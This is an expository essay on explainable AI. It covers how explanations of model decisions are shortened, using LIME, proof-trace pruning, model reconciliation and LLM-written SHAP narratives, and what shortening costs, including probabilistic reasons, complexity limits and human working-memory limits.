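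To find it, someone would need the sufficient reasons for every possible alert, not just this one. "Tracking signal off" would then appear as a third reason. Abeywickrama and colleagues call for these broader causal explanations, which would help engineers find unusual cases and decide under what conditions a system should operate.

Attribution graphs have the same limitation, and Ameisen and colleagues describe them as only "locally valid". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve. A graph for any one of these prompts would therefore be a poor guide to how the model produces the same word for the other eleven.

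They had more success with addition, because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, some estimating the rough size of the answer and another finding its last digit. Testing every sum showed that these paths were part of a general method, in which features for pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, feed into features for answers that end in 5.

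The wider test also exposed mistakes. The researchers had relied on examples of text alone when they concluded that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented "6 plus 9". They expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can try every possible input.

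## How explanations are shortened

Pruning an attribution graph leaves out causes, while grouping its features into supernodes merges them into larger units. Most other methods of shortening explanations do one or both.

### Leaving causes out and merging them

The ship alert has six causes. Leaving out the radio report reduces them to five, each as detailed as before. Merging the speed, track and radio report into "fishing", and the other three into "in a closed area", reduces them to two. Someone who reads the five causes knows exactly how the ship was moving but not that anyone reported it. The merged version shows that there was evidence of fishing but leaves out what it was.

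A program needs some way to decide which causes matter least before it can leave them out, and it needs names for the larger units before it can merge causes into them. People often have to supply those names. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) describes a driver assistance system that tells cars when to stop before a narrow stretch of road. In one of the paper's designs, engineers write a tree of possible causes by hand, with more detailed explanations further down. A short explanation could stop at "another vehicle has priority", while a longer one could add that it is an emergency vehicle. The tree is easy to adapt to different readers, but it can't explain events that the engineers didn't foresee.

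### Three rules for shortening a proof

Blom and colleagues use a program to shorten the traces from Consensus. The program sorts the contents of a trace into four types: knowledge that people told the system, background knowledge (such as the boundaries of fishing zones), inference rules, and conclusions. It then draws a graph with a node for each piece of knowledge and each use of a rule, and with arrows from the premises to the rule and from the rule to its conclusion.

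Three rules simplify the graph:

- **Flatten Logic** removes logical bookkeeping, which means restatements and steps that only join facts with "and", as in the long blizzard explanation.
- **Flatten Rules** removes the inference rules but keeps their premises and conclusions.
- **Filter Knowledge** removes background knowledge and reconnects the nodes on either side of the gap.

A trace of the ship alert in the style of Consensus would have about 20 lines: the ten in the full record, six that restate the facts, and four that join statements with "and". Flatten Logic cuts it back to the ten-line record. Flatten Rules then removes general statements such as "low speed and a zigzag track mean fishing". This leaves eight statements, which are the six facts plus "the ship is fishing" and "the ship is in a closed area". Filter Knowledge removes the zone map, so the shortest version has seven:

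The ship is moving slowly in a zigzag and there is a radio report of it fishing, so it is fishing. It is at point P during the closed season, so it is in a closed area.

Blom and colleagues want readers to be able to reach the same conclusion from every version. Here, readers could check the last step only if they already knew that point P lies in a closure zone.

All three rules delete nodes, but deletion can have the same effect as merging. In a scenario about a volcano, the longer explanation mentions swelling and cracks in the ground as evidence of rising magma, and grey steam as evidence of increased steaming. The shorter one keeps only the rising magma and the increased steaming, which are coarser units.

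### Which versions people preferred

To find out which types of information people wanted, Blom and colleagues recruited 123 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded people who wrote nonsense or took an implausibly short or long time, and analysed the answers of the remaining 111.

Each participant played the role of an analyst and saw six predictions about the weather or illegal activity at sea. Each prediction came with two explanations side by side, the more abstract one first. Participants rated both from 1 to 7 on whether they understood the prediction and whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. The study compared nine pairs of versions, using two scenarios for each. The average ratings for "satisfying" were:

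| Removed from the shorter version | Removed from the longer version | Shorter | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Nothing | 5.57 | 5.14 |
| Bookkeeping, rules | Nothing | 4.92 | 5.24 |
| Bookkeeping, background | Nothing | 4.94 | 5.82 |
| Bookkeeping, rules | Bookkeeping | 5.09 | 5.74 |
| Bookkeeping, background | Bookkeeping | 5.77 | 5.71 |
| All three | Bookkeeping | 4.95 | 6.24 |
| All three | Bookkeeping, rules | 5.05 | 5.83 |
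| All three | Bookkeeping, background | 4.90 | 6.23 |
| Bookkeeping, rules | Bookkeeping, background | 5.00 | 5.82 |

People generally preferred more detail, and the longer version scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons. But when the bookkeeping was the only difference, 65% said that the fullest version contained nothing helpful that the shorter one lacked, and many found it repetitive. Blom and colleagues report no significant difference between the ratings for this pair, but in their detailed results the fullest version scored significantly higher for sufficient detail and completeness (p = 0.018 for both).

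Removing the inference rules from explanations lowered the satisfaction rating from 5.74 to 5.09 in one comparison and from 6.23 to 4.90 in another. One participant found an explanation of a fog forecast "disjointed without explaining what the information is leading up to" when it lacked the rule that connected the weather conditions to fog. The rules always appeared as footnotes, though, so the layout may have contributed to the effect.

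The results for background knowledge were mixed, probably because the label covered very different kinds of information. In one comparison, about 75% of participants said that the longer version added nothing helpful. The extra background included the facts that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 and that the Celtic Sea is not alive. In another scenario, Filter Knowledge removed a forecast of high humidity from a warning about asthma caused by thunderstorms. Participants missed it, with good reason, since high humidity was one of the conditions in the system's rule for such warnings.

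Five experts with a defence background rated only the maritime scenarios. They also tended to rate the longer versions higher, often by a point or two, and disliked repetition and trivial steps. Most used the footnotes to confirm what they already found obvious. Five people are too few for statistical conclusions, but their comments were similar to those of the larger group.

The study measured which versions people preferred. Participants did not have to decide whether to send a patrol boat, so the versions they liked best might not have helped them choose correctly. They also saw the versions side by side, which showed them exactly what the shorter one lacked. People who saw only the shorter version might have been more satisfied with it.

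### Setting a limit on the number of features

The three rules need a trace whose steps have labels, which neural networks don't provide. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can explain any classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) because it uses only inputs and outputs. To explain why a classifier put a text in a category, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a simple model that gives each word a weight and adds the weights up.

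LIME chooses the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original classifier. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case in question, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. L adds up the squared errors over all the altered copies z:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original text x:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

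D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. For texts and images, the penalty Ω is zero if g uses no more than K features and infinite if it uses more, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME approximates them with Lasso, a statistical technique that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then recalculates the remaining weights.

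For the ship alert, the features are the six facts, and LIME could switch them on and off in all 64 combinations. If every combination counted equally, the weights would be:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Position, zone map, date | 0.16 each |
| Radio report | 0.09 |
| Low speed, zigzag track | 0.03 each |

With K = 4, the explanation would consist of the position, zone map, date and radio report, which happen to form one of the two sufficient reasons. Lowering K to 3 would remove all evidence that the ship was fishing.

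The result also depends on σ. If only the closest copies counted, which have just one fact switched off, the radio report would have a weight of zero because speed and track would keep the alert on without it. A designer who sets K = 4 therefore fixes the explanation's length, but its contents can still change with σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for images, where the features are patches of similar pixels. They used the same K throughout each experiment, though they suggest adapting it to how much the user can handle. Explaining a prediction by a random forest, a model that combined 1,000 decision trees in this case, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes.

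Even a short list of words can expose a serious fault in a model. One classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the posts' headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

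However, a weighted sum can't express "and" or "or". In the ship example with K = 4, the simple model would give this ship a score of 0.36, although the real system gives it a 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind when a model is very non-linear even near a single case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user.

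### Adjusting a robot's account of its journey

LIME's K controls only the number of features. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, let people vary an explanation in three ways. Their robot escorts visitors and carries objects around a university's buildings, and it can describe its route afterwards. The settings are:

- **Abstraction**, the vocabulary of the description. Its four levels use map coordinates, then angles, distances and times, then left and right turns, and finally landmarks such as corridors and kitchens.
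- **Specificity**, the amount of detail. The robot can describe the whole route at once, each floor separately, or every stretch between two points.
- **Locality**, the part of the route to describe. It can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around a landmark.

In the terms used here, abstraction is granularity and specificity is mainly scale. Locality leaves out whatever happened elsewhere.

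The program first chooses the vocabulary and labels the route with landmarks. It then keeps only the requested part of the route, divides it into segments, and fills in a sentence template for each one. For a trip from an office on the third floor to one on the seventh, a detailed account with landmarks had seven segments, including a corridor, an elevator, a bridge and a kitchen. A short account for someone interested only in the last floor was "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor".

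The settings allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 descriptions of each route. Rosenthal and colleagues generated all 36 for 24 routes and counted the words. Detailed accounts averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the level of abstraction, whereas accounts by floor averaged 14 to 21 and accounts of the whole route at once averaged 10 to 18. These two shorter kinds were longest at the most abstract level because the names of landmarks take more words than distances and times.

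The test showed that the program could vary its descriptions, but not that people found them useful. Choosing among 36 options could also be a burden. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents a later system for describing what robots do, with only three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs the user's attention, Info mode gives a summary without numbers or the names of parts, and Debug mode includes everything. The system is also designed not to repeat what it has already told the user, which shortens later messages without the user changing any settings.

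### Correcting only what the listener has wrong

A robot that avoids repeating itself takes account of what the listener has heard. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that goes further and chooses an explanation by comparing the robot's knowledge with the listener's. Its example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. To carry a block to another place, Fetch picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know Fetch could fall will think tucking in the arm is a waste of time.

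A full account of how the robot works would clear this up, but so would one fact: the robot must tuck in its arm before moving. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. They write the listener's beliefs about the task as a set of statements H and look for a corrected set H′ that solves this problem:

minimise |H′ Δ H| subject to C(plan, H′) = C*(H′)

H′ Δ H contains the statements that are in only one of the two sets, so its size is the number of corrections. C(plan, H′) is the cost of the robot's plan under the corrected beliefs, and C*(H′) is the lowest cost of any plan that would work under those beliefs. The condition means that the corrected listener can't think of a better plan. Every correction must also agree with the robot's own model.

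A program starts with the listener's beliefs and tries sets of corrections, from smallest to largest, until the robot's plan is the best one available under the corrected beliefs.

The shortest explanation can stop working if the observer learns more. For example, if the observer later discovers that Fetch must also crouch before moving, but doesn't know that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, the plan will seem to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second type, a minimally monotonic explanation, which no further true information can invalidate. For Fetch, this explanation states that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch and that the robot must crouch before moving.

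The researchers tested the method on three standard planning problems and simulated a listener by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In the eight tests with ten differences between the models, the minimally complete explanation had one to three statements. In the four tests with five differences, it had four or five, so it was barely shorter than a full list of the differences. The search can also be slow. For one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

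For the ship alert, this approach can give the opposite result to Filter Knowledge. A captain who knows the ship was fishing at point P, but has an old map, needs to be told only that point P is now in a closure zone. Filter Knowledge removes that fact because it counts as background. An operator who knows the zones by heart would instead need to be told that the ship was fishing there.

Finding out what the listener believes is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already has this information, in the same format as its own model, and that the listener can plan as well as the robot. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also identifies the assumption of a known listener as a limitation. The method treats every correction as equally hard to take in, unless someone assigns different weights. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) therefore describes length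 as only a first approximation of an explanation's complexity.

### Summaries by language models

Large language models can now write short explanations without templates or hand-built trees. They often start from SHAP, a method that scores each feature by averaging its effect on a prediction over all combinations of the other features. A program keeps the features with the largest scores, and the language model describes them in a few paragraphs.

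Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models this way. They gave each model the three most important features behind a prediction, along with the person's details, and set a limit of 250 words. The 400 cases came from four datasets about loans, jobs and education, and all involved an unfavourable decision. The researchers checked whether each text gave the right values for the features, the right direction (whether a feature helped or hurt the person) and the right order of importance:

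| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Omissions were rare, and even the weakest model mentioned 94% of the top three features. In 86% of the errors in direction, the models presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. In the job data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. The more expensive models made fewer mistakes, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better still.

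The word limit had a side effect when Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that race and gender had played no role in the decision. In the law school data, texts with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for texts without it. The model added it for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants, so Van den Bulck and colleagues concluded that non-white applicants received less explanation.

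Automatic checks can catch many of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) limited each text to four features and ten sentences. A language model extracted every feature's value, direction and rank from the text, and a simple program compared them with the SHAP scores. The language model then rewrote the text to correct any errors. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two rounds of corrections reduced the number of texts with errors from 30 to 3 out of 100. The starting texts were the worst of four batches from an older DeepSeek model, which left plenty of room for improvement.

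More elaborate versions did worse. When a second language model gave detailed advice on how to fix the errors, nine faulty texts remained. Adding a reviewer to make the prose flow better lowered the accuracy of the ranking on four of the five datasets. The check also accepts vague wording. A text that replaces "five absences" with "many absences" counts as correct because there is no number to compare, although the reader has lost a detail.

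Templates remain an alternative to language models where a system works by rules. *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (Colombo and Ceri, 2025) analyses a system's business rules in advance to find every pattern of reasoning that can occur, and prepares text for each one. The paper reports that these explanations are comparable in quality to those from language models and are guaranteed to be correct and complete, whereas language models may leave out something critical. Templates also avoid sending financial data to an outside company's servers. This approach would suit the ship monitor, which has only four rules.

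## What a shorter explanation leaves out or gets wrong

A shorter explanation can be less complete, less sound or both. Deleting a true statement from a list makes the list less complete but doesn't change whether the other statements are true. However, a reader who assumes the shorter list is complete can infer a rule that the system doesn't follow.

### Leaving out the date

Suppose the captain of the flagged ship is told, "The system flagged your ship because it was moving slowly in a zigzag at point P, which is in a closure zone." This is true but leaves out the date. The captain might then conclude that the system flags every ship that moves like this at point P, which is false outside the closed season.

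How often the explanation is false depends on the length of the season. If the season lasts 90 days a year, the facts in the explanation lead to an alert on about 25% of days (90 ÷ 365). If it lasts 350 days, they lead to an alert on about 96% of days, and the omission looks harmless.

The omission may harm the captain. With the longer season, the explanation fails on only 15 days a year, but those are the only days when the captain could fish there without setting off an alert. The percentage measures how often an explanation holds, not how much the missing fact matters to the reader.

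### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason guarantees a decision. A probabilistic reason only has to lead to the same decision with a stated probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition like this:

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Here x is the case, f(x) is the decision and S is the set of facts in the explanation. The variable z is a randomly drawn case that shares those facts with x, and δ is the required probability. With δ = 0.95, the captain's explanation would pass if the season lasted 350 days and fail if it lasted 90.

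Lowering δ can shorten explanations a lot or hardly at all. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, looked for the shortest reasons behind up to 500 decisions by each of seven decision trees. These are the average numbers of facts for four of the trees:

| What the tree classified | Tests on the branch | Certain | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
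| Emails (spam or not) | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| People's incomes | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Printed letters | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Accepting a 5% chance of error halved the length of explanations for spam but shortened those for letters by only 0.2 facts, probably because telling 26 letters apart takes nearly all the facts. With another type of model, which classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, accepting a 10% chance of error cut the average explanation from 10.7 facts to 3.6, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom might want the full explanation.

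These probabilities assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely. In real emails, some words tend to appear together, so a reason that holds for 95% of possible emails could hold for a larger or smaller share of the emails people receive.

The stated probability can also be wrong. Anchors, a method from the team that developed LIME, estimates it by testing altered copies of a case. Izza and colleagues ran Anchors with a target of 95%, drawing the copies evenly from all combinations to match their own assumption. On average, its explanations missed the target for six of the seven trees, and for one tree they held only 32% of the time. These explanations are unsound as well as incomplete, because their stated reliability is wrong.

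*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) points out that probabilistic reasons can be arbitrarily smaller than the shortest reasons that guarantee the outcome. Suppose an alarm goes off when at least 30 of 100 sensors are on, and today all 100 are. A reason that guarantees the alarm has to list 30 sensors. But if each sensor is normally on half the time, independently of the others, the alarm goes off more than 99.9% of the time anyway. If a reason only has to make the alarm 99% likely (δ = 0.99), the shortest one contains no facts, which makes it useless as an explanation.

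### When even the whole input is not enough

The ship monitor always uses the same six facts, so a list of all six is certain to be enough. Texts and molecules vary in size, so there may be no such guarantee for them. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a review that consists of the word "great". The review is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative. If an explanation has to be a passage from the text, even quoting the whole review can't guarantee a positive label for every text that contains it.

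Weinbauer and colleagues found such pairs in nine of the ten datasets they searched. In a collection of phrases from film reviews, 21% of the entries appeared inside an entry with a different label, though this figure is high partly because the collection includes fragments of its own sentences. The problem comes from the correct labels, so every classifier that gets these cases right will have it. Weaker guarantees have limits too. For one molecule in a set of 183, some of which cause mutations, no explanation made of its parts could hold with a probability above 73%.

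When an explanation consists of a few words from the input, researchers often test it by deleting all the other words and checking that the decision stays the same. "Great" would pass this test as an explanation for why a classifier rated "a great film" positive, but the classifier could still rate "not a great film" negative. Passing shows only that the classifier didn't need the rest of that particular text.

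### Why a much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

A designer might prefer to sum up the whole system in a simple rule. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any such rule, if it is much simpler than the model, must disagree with the model for at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a program that gives an output for every input, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job. For a model f and an explanation g:

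if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for some input x

The constant c depends only on the kind of computer that runs the programs. The proof is by contradiction. If g gave the same output as f for every input, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f. The shortest program for f could then be no longer than the one for g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

One disagreement isn't much, and it could be on an input that never occurs. If a summary of the ship monitor left out radio reports, it would be wrong only about ships in closed areas whose speed and track didn't already count as fishing, and there may be very few of those. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. This theorem isn't enough to show that, because most people would call one error in a billion negligible.

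The theorem also depends on how complex a model's behaviour is, which can be very different from its size. If a network with a billion weights had learned to do exactly what the ship monitor does, the monitor's four rules would explain its behaviour perfectly. No program can calculate K for every model, so there is no general way to find out which large models have a short explanation.

Explaining one case is easier than explaining a whole model. Rao shows that, for any limit on complexity, the best explanation of the cases around a particular one is at least as accurate as the best explanation of the whole model.

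Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that does apply to single cases, including the partly random outputs of language models. They call an explanation "completely faithful" if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone likes. Apart from some small terms, their result is:

average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

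Surprise is low when the AI gives the right answers a high probability. The complexity of an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If the right answers are complex and surprise is low, a completely faithful explanation of the AI has to be long.

This limit is serious for essays and images but hardly matters for a loan decision or a ship alert, because a very short program can output "yes" or "no". For the ship alert, "the system raises an alert with probability 1" would count as a completely faithful explanation, although it gives no reason for the alert.

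Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for the application. They leave open what limits apply to partly faithful explanations, which include almost every explanation a bank customer or a ship's captain would read.

### The cost of finding the shortest reason

A short reason can exist and still take too long to find. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all cases of such a problem. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Their results and later ones, which Bassan and colleagues and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026)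 summarise, include these:

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Smallest overturning change | Fast | NP-hard |
| Shortest probabilistic reason | NP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-hard and NP^PP-hard problems are harder than the hardest problems in NP. With a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is difficult, because some combination of the other inputs might change the decision. To check a probabilistic reason exactly, a program has to work out how many combinations change the decision.

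Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved the result about probabilistic reasons in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019). They proved it for Boolean circuits, which combine yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not" and are a special case of neural networks. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), the result assumes that all combinations of inputs are equally likely and that δ is at least 50% but less than 100%.

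Accepting a reason that is only close to the shortest doesn't make the search much easier. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, for a circuit with d inputs, no fast program can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero, unless P = NP (which would mean that fast methods exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check). For small α, even that guarantee would be barely better than listing every input. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) has similar results for a common type of neural network, including networks whose inputs can take any numerical value.

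Probabilistic reasons cause difficulties even for decision trees, because adding a fact can make a reason less reliable. Take a ship that the monitor did not flag, because it was fishing in a closure zone during the open season. Suppose that half of all ships are fishing, half are in the zone, these are independent of each other and of the date, and the closed season lasts 90 days:

| Facts in the explanation | Probability of no alert |
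|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Fishing | 88% |
| Fishing, in the zone | 75% |
| Fishing, in the zone, open season | 100% |

With δ = 0.9, the explanation "fishing" fails even though an empty explanation passes. When a program looks for a reason that guarantees the result, once a set fails, it can rule out every smaller set contained in it. Here a smaller set may still pass, so the program may have to try many more sets.

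Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem disappears when a program averages over all cases, because an extra fact then never lowers the probability. Given a fixed dataset, a program can quickly find a set of facts that is enough on average and includes no unnecessary ones, even for a neural network. An auditor could use that set to learn which facts the ship monitor generally relies on, but the captain would still not know why it flagged this particular ship.

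### Typical cases can be easier

The hardness results apply to the worst cases, and many real cases are much easier. On a laptop, Izza and colleagues found the shortest probabilistic reasons for their decision trees in less than 20 seconds on average, even for a tree with 3,261 nodes. A faster method took at most about a hundredth of a second. It didn't always find the shortest reason, but for each tree, at least 96% of its reasons contained no unnecessary facts.

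*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* also describes a more general result from 2021. If a decision tree with at most k tests per branch imitates a complex model well, then for a randomly drawn case, the facts tested on its branch will very probably give a probabilistic reason of size k for the model's decision. This result is encouraging for ordinary cases, but people often ask for an explanation because their case is unusual.

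### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She also disputes that simpler models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions.

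Izza and colleagues reply that simple models need explaining too, since decision trees often test more facts than a decision needs. They are right that this makes a tree's explanation longer than necessary, but it doesn't weaken Rudin's case much, because the extra tests don't make the explanation false.

A more serious objection is that some tasks are too complex for a simple model. Suzuki and Wang note that programs couldn't generate text well enough before large language models. If the right answers are that complex, their inequality implies that a model short enough to read would perform badly. Rudin's advice fits the ship monitor and credit scoring much better than a chatbot.

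### When leaving things out helps

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) takes the view that an explanation people can understand must be reductive and is therefore "only approximately correct". This makes every omission sound like a defect, but some philosophers think the right omissions improve an explanation.

As Blom and colleagues summarise the debate, Weatherson argued that good explanations strike a balance between too much and too little detail. Blanchard gives a way of finding the balance: keep the details that help people identify what would have changed the outcome, and drop the rest. Suppose there had been no radio report about the ship. An explanation could describe its speed in three ways:

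- "The ship was moving at 2.6 knots" is too specific, since the captain might think that 3 knots would have been fine.
- "The ship was moving" is too general to show what the captain could have done differently.
- "The ship was moving at less than 4 knots" contains less information about the ship than the exact speed does, but it shows which change would have prevented the alert.

Aronowitz and Lombrozo, whom Blom and colleagues also discuss, see more value in concrete detail. They argue that a story with a sequence of events lets people replay the situation in their minds and apply it to new ones. A captain planning the next trip may need only the 4-knot threshold, while an investigator working out what happened that morning would want the story.

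Scientists also simplify by assuming things they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisation. A physicist might ignore air resistance when calculating how a ball falls. LIME similarly explains a decision with a weighted sum, as if each fact contributed separately. Blom and colleagues mention the idea that several idealisations, each with different distortions, can together help people understand something. But a loan applicant who sees a list of weights may not know that the bank's model doesn't add them up, whereas the physicist knows that air resistance is missing and when it matters.

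### Less complete but not less correct

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose giving up completeness but keeping what they call fidelity, which is close to soundness here. Under their proposal, an explanation may leave out calculations and minor factors as long as everything that remains is true of the system. It may also use coarser terms if it keeps the structure that matters for the decision and makes clear that it is an approximation. It must never give reasons that the system didn't use, and it must be more complete when the stakes are higher.

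By this standard, a weighted sum could be acceptable if it came with a warning that it is approximate and didn't hide an important "and" or "or". The proposal is also compatible with the mathematical limits. Suzuki and Wang's "complete faithfulness" requires both completeness and soundness, so developers can give it up without accepting false statements.

Meske and colleagues also distinguish fidelity from factual truth, because an explanation can be entirely sound and still repeat the system's mistakes, such as those caused by an out-of-date map.

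The proposal comes from a review of earlier research and from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, so it isn't evidence that such explanations work better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides some experimental support for protecting correctness. It found that people predicted an AI's decisions less accurately when its explanations were only 70% or 55% correct.

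The hard part is deciding which factors are minor. Every statement in the captain's explanation is true, but it could suggest that point P is closed all year. Meske and colleagues leave experts in the field and the organisation using the system to decide which factors an explanation must always include. The captain's explanation should always include the date, even if the closed season lasts 350 days, and adding "during the closed season" takes only four words.

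## How much detail people can follow

Every fact added to an explanation gives the reader one more thing to combine with the rest. People can combine only a few things at once because they have to keep them all in working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about.

### The limits of working memory

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* contrasts this with Cowan's later estimate of about four chunks, or meaningful groups of items. For example, 911 007 101 123 is twelve digits but four chunks. The limit also depends on the material, since people can recall around eight digits but hold only one or two shaded cubes in mind.

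Readers can look back at a written explanation to check its wording, but they still have to keep track of how its parts fit together, and memory seems to fail there first. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on words picked at random. People made more mistakes with longer lists, but they nearly always confused the right word with another from the same list, so they remembered the words but not which was which.

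*Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* puts the limit for young adults at four related things in a single decision. The ship alert depends on six facts, so few people could take in the whole formula at once. It is easier to work out whether the ship was fishing, then whether it was in a closed area, and then combine the two answers. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports an experiment in which 63 of 86 participants answered both questions correctly when the problem split into two sets of three items, but only 50 did when they had to combine four items at once.

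Merging several facts into one concept, such as "fishing", also helps, but *Planning Following Stroke* notes that people then temporarily lose access to the relationships between those facts. For example, a dial can show speed as the position of a pointer, but not how speed depends on distance and time. A captain who thinks only of "fishing" would have to go back to the separate facts to see that the alert didn't need the radio report.

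### Lines, concepts and repeated terms

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how different kinds of complexity affect people who use a set of rules. The study used invented aliens with strange diets and illnesses, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question showed some facts about an alien, a set of rules, and a recommended meal or medicine. Participants said whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

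The rule sets had two, six or ten lines. In separate experiments, the researchers varied how many new concepts the rules introduced and how often the same terms appeared. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a similar study with 900 recruits, of whom 367 qualified. They added two kinds of question. One asked participants to work out the recommendation themselves, and the other asked whether changing one fact would make a right recommendation wrong, or the reverse. The table shows how many seconds each change added for people who answered correctly:

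| Change to the rules | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Defining concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more use of the same terms | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

In every version, adding a new concept slowed people down more than adding a line. Using ten lines instead of two added 26 to 30 seconds in the first study but 8 to 9 in the second, where the effect was statistically significant in just one of the two domains. Repeated terms added so little time that Lage and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect from chance.

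People were faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the concept had its own definition, although both teams expected the opposite. But the concepts in the experiments were arbitrary. One rule defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so the name didn't help people understand the rule. The result may not apply to the ship alert, because readers already know what "fishing" means and may well find the word easier than repeated mentions of "low speed and a zigzag track".

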